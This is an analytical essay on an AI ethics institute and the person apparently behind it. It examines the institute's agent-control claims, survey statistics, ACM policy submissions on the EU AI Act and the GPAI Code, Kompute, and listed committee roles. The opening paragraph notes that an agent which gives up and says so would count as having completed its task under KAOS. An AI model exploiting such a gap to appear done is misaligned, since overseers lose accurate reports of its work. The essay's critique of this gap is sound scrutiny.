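The institute also claims that these controls implement its ninth principle, on human alignment. They help with interruption, because an operator can cancel a background task or shut down an always-on agent. But KAOS treats a background task's goal as achieved once the agent replies without using a tool. An agent that gives up and says so would meet that test, which is the kind of gap between measurement and intention that the institute warns about in the principle.

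A commenter on Hacker News objected that KAOS solves "the easy part", because most organisations still can't get an agent to do anything useful. *Autonomous Agentic Systems* concedes that Kubernetes won't improve a bad model. But the commenter underrates permissions and limits, which become more important as agents get better at their tasks.

### What practitioners reported in 2025

The Institute for Ethical AI received 135 responses to its 2025 survey between 31 August and 1 December, compared with 177 for the 2024 edition, according to its *State of Production ML reports*. Respondents chose to take part, so the results describe them and not the profession as a whole. Between 64 and 135 people answered each question in 2025.

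Monitoring was the most common challenge, at 42%, followed by access to training data, at 37%. Although 59% of respondents worked with language models, demand forecasting was the most common use of machine learning, at 52%. For 43% of respondents, fewer than one in ten of their models handled requests in real time. The rest presumably ran in batches, as a weekly demand forecast would, and batch jobs give a team less reason to use a system like Seldon Core.

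The report compares each figure with 2024. Monitoring fell by three points, and the share of respondents whose organisation had an AI risk and governance function rose by 21 points, from 20% to 41%. If these were two random samples of 100 people, the margin of error for the second change would be:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.12

The rise would then be between about 9 and 33 points. The same formula gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way for monitoring, so a fall of three points could easily be chance.

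The formula doesn't account for a change in who responded, and the two groups were clearly different. The share who gave their country as "USA" fell from 18% to 4%. The share using Amazon's cloud service fell from 54% to 32%, which is hard to believe if the same companies responded, since switching cloud providers is slow and expensive.

The share of respondents at organisations with more than 1,000 employees also rose, from 44% to about 54%. Even if every one of those organisations had a governance function and no smaller one did, this shift would add only ten points, so company size alone probably doesn't explain the 21-point rise. Some of the rise may be real, but a smaller share of American respondents and a greater willingness to answer among people interested in governance could also have contributed.

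### The newsletter's 29% and the report's 66%

In its newsletter announcing the results, the institute wrote that "about 29% of organisations" had set up a central machine learning platform team, but the figure in the report is 66%. Respondents could tick several functions, and the report's percentages for the five options add up to 227%. The newsletter's 29% matches the platform team option's share of all the ticks (66 divided by 227).

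| Function | Report, 2025 | Share of ticks | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central machine learning team | 66% | 29.1% | 29% |
| Data platform organisation | 63% | 27.8% | 27% |
| AI risk and governance | 41% | 18.1% | 17% |
| Developer productivity team | 36% | 15.9% | Not given |
| AI inventory | 21% | 9.3% | 9% |

The match is close but not exact. The newsletter presented its figures as shares of organisations, but they appear to be shares of ticks. If ten companies each tick both "machine learning team" and "data team", all ten have a machine learning team, but that option receives only half the ticks.

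Shares of ticks can also make a steady figure look like a decline. In both 2024 and 2025, 66% of respondents had a central machine learning team. But these teams made up 34% of ticks in 2024, when the percentages added up to 195%, and 29% in 2025.

In another issue of the newsletter, the Institute for Ethical AI put monitoring at 16%, up two points, whereas the report has it at 42%, down three. Converting the report's figures to shares of all ticks explains the 16% but not the rise, because the 2024 figure becomes about 17% and monitoring would still have fallen. The institute took the rise as a sign that organisations were becoming more aware of the risks of production machine learning, but the report's figures don't support that.

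## Committee work and advice on AI regulation

The institute also gives counts of its public policy successes, which are harder to check than survey percentages. The best evidence of Saucedo's own part in this work comes from a separate body, the Europe Technology Policy Committee of the ACM (ACM Europe TPC), which advises European lawmakers on computing. The committee named him as a principal author of its comments on the proposed EU AI Act.

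### The draft AI Act

The European Commission published its draft AI regulation in April 2021 and took comments until 6 August. JD Supra, a legal news site, counted 304 responses. Article 6 of the draft classified a system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its use appeared in Annex III, a list covering eight areas. Article 7 let the Commission add uses to the list, but only within those areas.

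The committee asked for a more precise hierarchy of risk in both articles. The draft applied the same duties to every system on the list, however little the system influenced the final decision.

The adopted law partly fixed this. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, which the draft didn't do. The law kept both routes into the high-risk category, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Consultation on High-Risk AI Systems*, but Article 6(3) now exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task.

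Suppose our lender uses one program to separate payslips from bank statements and an agent to recommend rejections. The sorting program could qualify for an exemption, but the agent couldn't, because it profiles individual applicants and the law never exempts a listed system that profiles people. The agent's provider would need a risk-management system, automatic logs and procedures for human oversight, according to an introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The lender would also have to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

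The exemption test is a better filter than the draft had, but it hardly makes the law's risk categories finer. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ebers, describes four broad categories (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk). These remain in the law, and a system that fails the exemption test must meet all the high-risk duties.

The change is also hard to credit to the committee. Parliament's version of the law contained a "significant risk" test, and the Council, which represents the member states, had a condition of its own. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology trade association, urged negotiators to combine the two. It also wanted providers to document why they qualified for an exemption, instead of having to notify the authorities as proposed. The final law requires documentation and an entry in a public register, so DIGITALEUROPE has at least as strong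 a claim to have influenced Article 6 as ACM does.

Some of the other responses asked for different changes. The digital rights network EDRi, in *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), wanted the Commission to be able to add whole new areas to the list, but Article 7 still limits the Commission to the existing ones. Smuha and colleagues (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, complained that the draft left too much to providers' discretion. An exemption that providers assess for themselves probably made that problem worse, which is a real drawback of the precision that ACM and DIGITALEUROPE wanted.

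People were still arguing about the boundary in 2026. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, warned that examples in the Commission's draft guidelines could lead to inconsistent decisions, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. According to Commission text from 2026, the EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as lending and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

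### When a credit model counts as AI

In December 2024 the committee returned to the more basic question of what the law means by an AI system. The Act excludes simpler traditional software, and the Commission was unsure how to treat statistical methods such as logistic regression. Lenders were using logistic regression long before anyone called it AI. It multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default.

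In *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee wanted the Commission to classify systems by the risk of using them rather than by technique. It used credit scoring as an example. A lender could combine several logistic regressions, then combine those combinations, and nobody could say at what point the result stopped being statistics and became machine learning.

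That seems right for lending, because a rejected applicant loses the same loan whichever method the lender used. But the committee also complained that the definition was already too broad, since it could cover ordinary tools that reorganise code or scan it for security flaws. Dropping the exception for statistics would bring in even more old software. Most of it would face few requirements, because the law imposes heavy ones only on risky uses, but its owners would still have to check which requirements applied.

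The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude programs that use linear or logistic regression to speed up established optimisation methods, but set no level of complexity at which a credit model comes under the law.

### The GPAI Code of Practice

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The EU's rules for companies that provide these models began to apply in August 2025, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The GPAI Code of Practice, published a month earlier, is a voluntary guide to complying with the rules. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* explains that the code's sections on transparency and copyright cover all GPAI models, while its safety and security section covers only models with systemic risk. Those are the most capable models,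 whose failures could cause serious harm across the EU.

On 27 November 2024, the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee sent 12 recommendations on the first draft, in *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024). It commented on the second draft on 15 January 2025 in a document with the same title, which updated the original 12 recommendations and added two. Neither submission lists an author.

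Saucedo probably contributed to the committee's submissions to the Commission. The committee pointed the Commission to the MLSecOps framework of "the Institute for Ethical ML", his own organisation. It also asked for more attention to time-series and tabular data, and used demand forecasting as its example of a harmless use at a time when he was running forecasting systems at Zalando. Other members could have raised any of these points, so this is weaker evidence than a named credit would be. The committee didn't mention its connection with the institute when it recommended the framework, although it suggested in the same submission that scientific work be checked for declarations of competing interests.

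The Code was for companies that make models, but many measures in the first draft depended on how someone used a model. The committee wanted the Commission either to limit the Code to development and release, or to cover deployment explicitly and bring more deployers into the working groups. In January it accepted that the second draft focused more on providers, but thought the draft still set too many expectations for deployers.

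The final Code binds only the providers that sign it. It still commits them to considering how people will use a model and watching for problems after release, and it's hard to see how they could assess risk otherwise. The committee had told the Commission in December that risk depends on the combination of the model, the system around it and how it is used.

The first draft treated the automated use of models for AI research as a systemic risk. The committee asked the Commission to remove this item, arguing that faster research shouldn't count as harmful to European science. It also objected to the phrase "long horizon planning, forecasting and strategising" in a list of dangerous capabilities, since many companies forecast demand at low risk.

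The final Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Automated research isn't one of them. But it and long-horizon forecasting remain on a list of capabilities that providers should consider as possible sources of risk, which is at most a partial success for the committee.

The Commission had good reason not to go further. Automated research can help science, but it can also produce dangerous models faster than anyone can test them, and the committee addressed only the benefit. The point about forecasting is a fair complaint about wording, but the code was for the most capable general-purpose models and would never have affected a retailer's forecast of coat sales.

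In January the committee proposed a register to track known violations, including breaches of copyright and security, with records kept for perhaps five years. It presented the register as an extension of the second draft's performance indicators. According to techUK (2025), a British trade association, the third draft dropped those indicators as a separate element.

The final Code has no general register of the kind the committee described, but providers must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. That period matches the one in ACM's comments and may have come from them, but it is also a common period for keeping records, so the drafters could have chosen it independently.

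The committee had more success with a smaller request. It suggested replacing "deployment" with "release", because the draft used "deployment" for making a model available, while the Act calls a company a deployer when it uses an AI system. The final Code mostly uses the Act's own phrase, "making available on the market", which removes the confusion.

### Counting adopted recommendations

The committee wrote in January 2025 that the second draft had integrated eight of its first 12 recommendations. The four left out concerned the Code's scope, tiers of risk, automated research and the word "deployment".

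The committee was generous in what it counted as "integrated". One of the eight asked for technical and non-technical specialists to take part in evaluations, and the committee counted it as integrated even though it found only "an indirect reference" to such people in the draft. Another asked for cooperation with bodies such as the UK AI Safety Institute, and for this one the committee cited an explicit reference in the draft.

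ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that the final Code reflected "several" of the committee's recommendations. Anyone can check this by comparing the committee's two submissions with the published Code, but a match wouldn't show that ACM caused it, because other groups may have asked for similar things. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that contributed to all four of the Code's working groups, also said that the final version reflected most of its recommendations.

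The Institute for Ethical AI claims much more on its home page: "20+ recommendations adopted" across the EU Code and "the UK framework". The UK framework is presumably the British government's 2023 approach to AI regulation, on which Saucedo says he worked for ACM. The institute doesn't list the recommendations beside the figure or say who made them.

ACM Europe TPC made 14 recommendations on the Code. Even if the Code had adopted all of them, at least six more would have to come from the UK framework or the institute's separate submissions to reach the institute's total. By the committee's own count, the Code adopted eight, which leaves at least 12 to come from those other sources. The institute may be counting parts of recommendations separately, or including work by other groups that its members belonged to. In its relaunch announcement, the institute says only that "several" recommendations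 were adopted across EU and UK policy, which is much easier to believe.

Neither the EU Code nor the British framework is binding law. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and the framework gave existing regulators a set of principles without putting them into statute.

The institute's other totals mostly measure activity. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *Policy written by practitioners* reports technical responses to 11 out of 11 major European digital instruments and more than 30 policy products since 2020. The institute chose which instruments to count, and two of them are British. It also says it contributed to the "planning, creation and execution" of the AI Act, which goes well beyond what a consultation response shows, since anyone could send one.

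### Kompute and the Linux Foundation

Saucedo's work with the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects, includes committees and a software framework, Kompute, for running general calculations on graphics cards. These cards can do thousands of simple operations at once, which suits machine learning as well as drawing images. Engineers often program them through CUDA, which works only on Nvidia cards. Kompute uses Vulkan, an interface that several makers support, so the same program can run on cards from different companies and on some phones.

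A program that uses Kompute puts its data into arrays and copies them to the graphics card's memory. The card then runs a small piece of code, called a shader, on many elements in parallel, while the program can do other work. When the shader finishes, the program copies the results back. Vulkan requires programmers to manage memory and timing in great detail, and Kompute handles much of this.

The lender's logistic regression shows when this helps. A million applicants with 20 numbers each take up about 80 megabytes, at four bytes per number. Scoring them once needs so little arithmetic that copying the data to the card could take as long as the calculation. Training the model may take hundreds of passes over the same data, but the program copies it only once, so the card is much more likely to save time.

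The institute says it donated Kompute to the Linux Foundation in 2021, when Saucedo was working at Seldon. Such a donation puts a project under neutral management, which can reassure companies that don't want to depend on code someone else controls.

EuroPython's 2022 and 2023 biographies of Saucedo describe him as chair of the foundation's "GPU Acceleration Kompute Committee", apparently a role in running the project his institute had donated. A 2023 PyCon DE biography instead lists him as chair of the "ML Security Committee", and by 2024 Saucedo was using the name "AI Security Committee", probably for the same group. He may have chaired the security and Kompute committees at the same time, but the 2023 EuroPython biography repeats most of the previous year's text and so may have been out of date.

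### A seat on ACM's Council

Saucedo's biographies also describe him as a Member-at-Large of the ACM Council, the society's highest authority. This is his best-confirmed appointment, as an ACM list of Members-at-Large archived in August 2021 includes him.

The dates of Saucedo's term on the Council have to be inferred. ACM elects these members in even-numbered years, according to Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine. The two elected in 2022 were Rashmi Mohan and Michelle Zhou, both for four years, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *CCC Council Member Elisa Bertino Elected as ACM Vice President* (2022). Saucedo was already on the Council in 2021, didn't win a seat in 2022 and still claimed one in 2023. A term from 2020 to 2024 fits this record, and ACM gives those dates for Nancy Amato, who appears on the same 2021 list.

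In 2024 he ran for another term, from July 2024 to June 2028, and ACM published his candidate statement. The institute lists the seat as active, which suggests that he won.

The institute also describes either him or a colleague as "Founding Chair" of ACM's AI policy committee in Europe, with "Europe TPC" in brackets after the title. Saucedo told ACM's voters only that he led AI initiatives within the Europe TPC. He would surely have mentioned chairing the whole committee, so the title more likely refers to a smaller group on AI.

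### Roles at the Commission, the UN and standards bodies

The institute lists 13 "mandates", six of them active, but doesn't say who holds them. The table includes all 13, along with his authorship of the AI Act comments and his Linux Foundation roles.

| Role | Kind of role | Who states it |
|---|---|---|
| Member-at-Large, ACM Council | Elected seat | ACM, for 2021 |
| Comments on the draft AI Act | Principal author | ACM |
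| ACM's AI policy committee in Europe | Founding chair | The institute |
| ACM's AI policy committee for Latin America | Founding member | The institute |
| ACM's AI policy work | Committee member | The institute |
| Linux Foundation committees on Kompute and AI security | Chair | Saucedo |
| European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI | Reserve | The institute |
| European AI Alliance | Open membership | The institute |
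| Frontier AI Forum, European Commission | Member | The institute |
| GPAI Code of Practice | Participant in the drafting | The institute |
| UN advisory group on AI | Expert | Saucedo and the institute |
| UN data governance guidelines | Chair of the principles committee | The institute |
| IEEE P700x standards on ethics in technology | Early member | The institute |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | Early member | The institute |
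| OWASP's work on AI agents | Reviewer | The institute |

"Mandate" is too strong a word for some of these roles. Anyone can join the European AI Alliance, an online forum, and close to 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the GPAI Code. The reserve place for the High-Level Expert Group meant that the Commission could have called on him or a colleague if a member left.

The standards roles, as described, are also modest. IEEE working groups are generally open to volunteers, while experts usually join ISO/IEC work through a national standards body. An "early member" may have drafted important passages or only attended a few meetings.

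In his 2024 election statement, Saucedo called himself an "AI Expert" for the UN's "High-Level Expert Group on AI", while the institute calls the same or a similar role "AI Expert, UN AI Advisory Committee". He may have mixed up two names, since the High-Level Expert Group on AI was the European Commission's panel and the UN's main panel in 2024 was the High-level Advisory Body on AI. The title "AI Expert" also doesn't show whether the UN appointed him to the panel or consulted him from outside.

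The institute also lists an active role, with no start date, as chair of a "Principles Committee" for data governance guidelines at the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. If this role is Saucedo's, it would carry more responsibility than his other UN role, because a chair, unlike a member of an open forum, can set an agenda and settle what goes into a draft.
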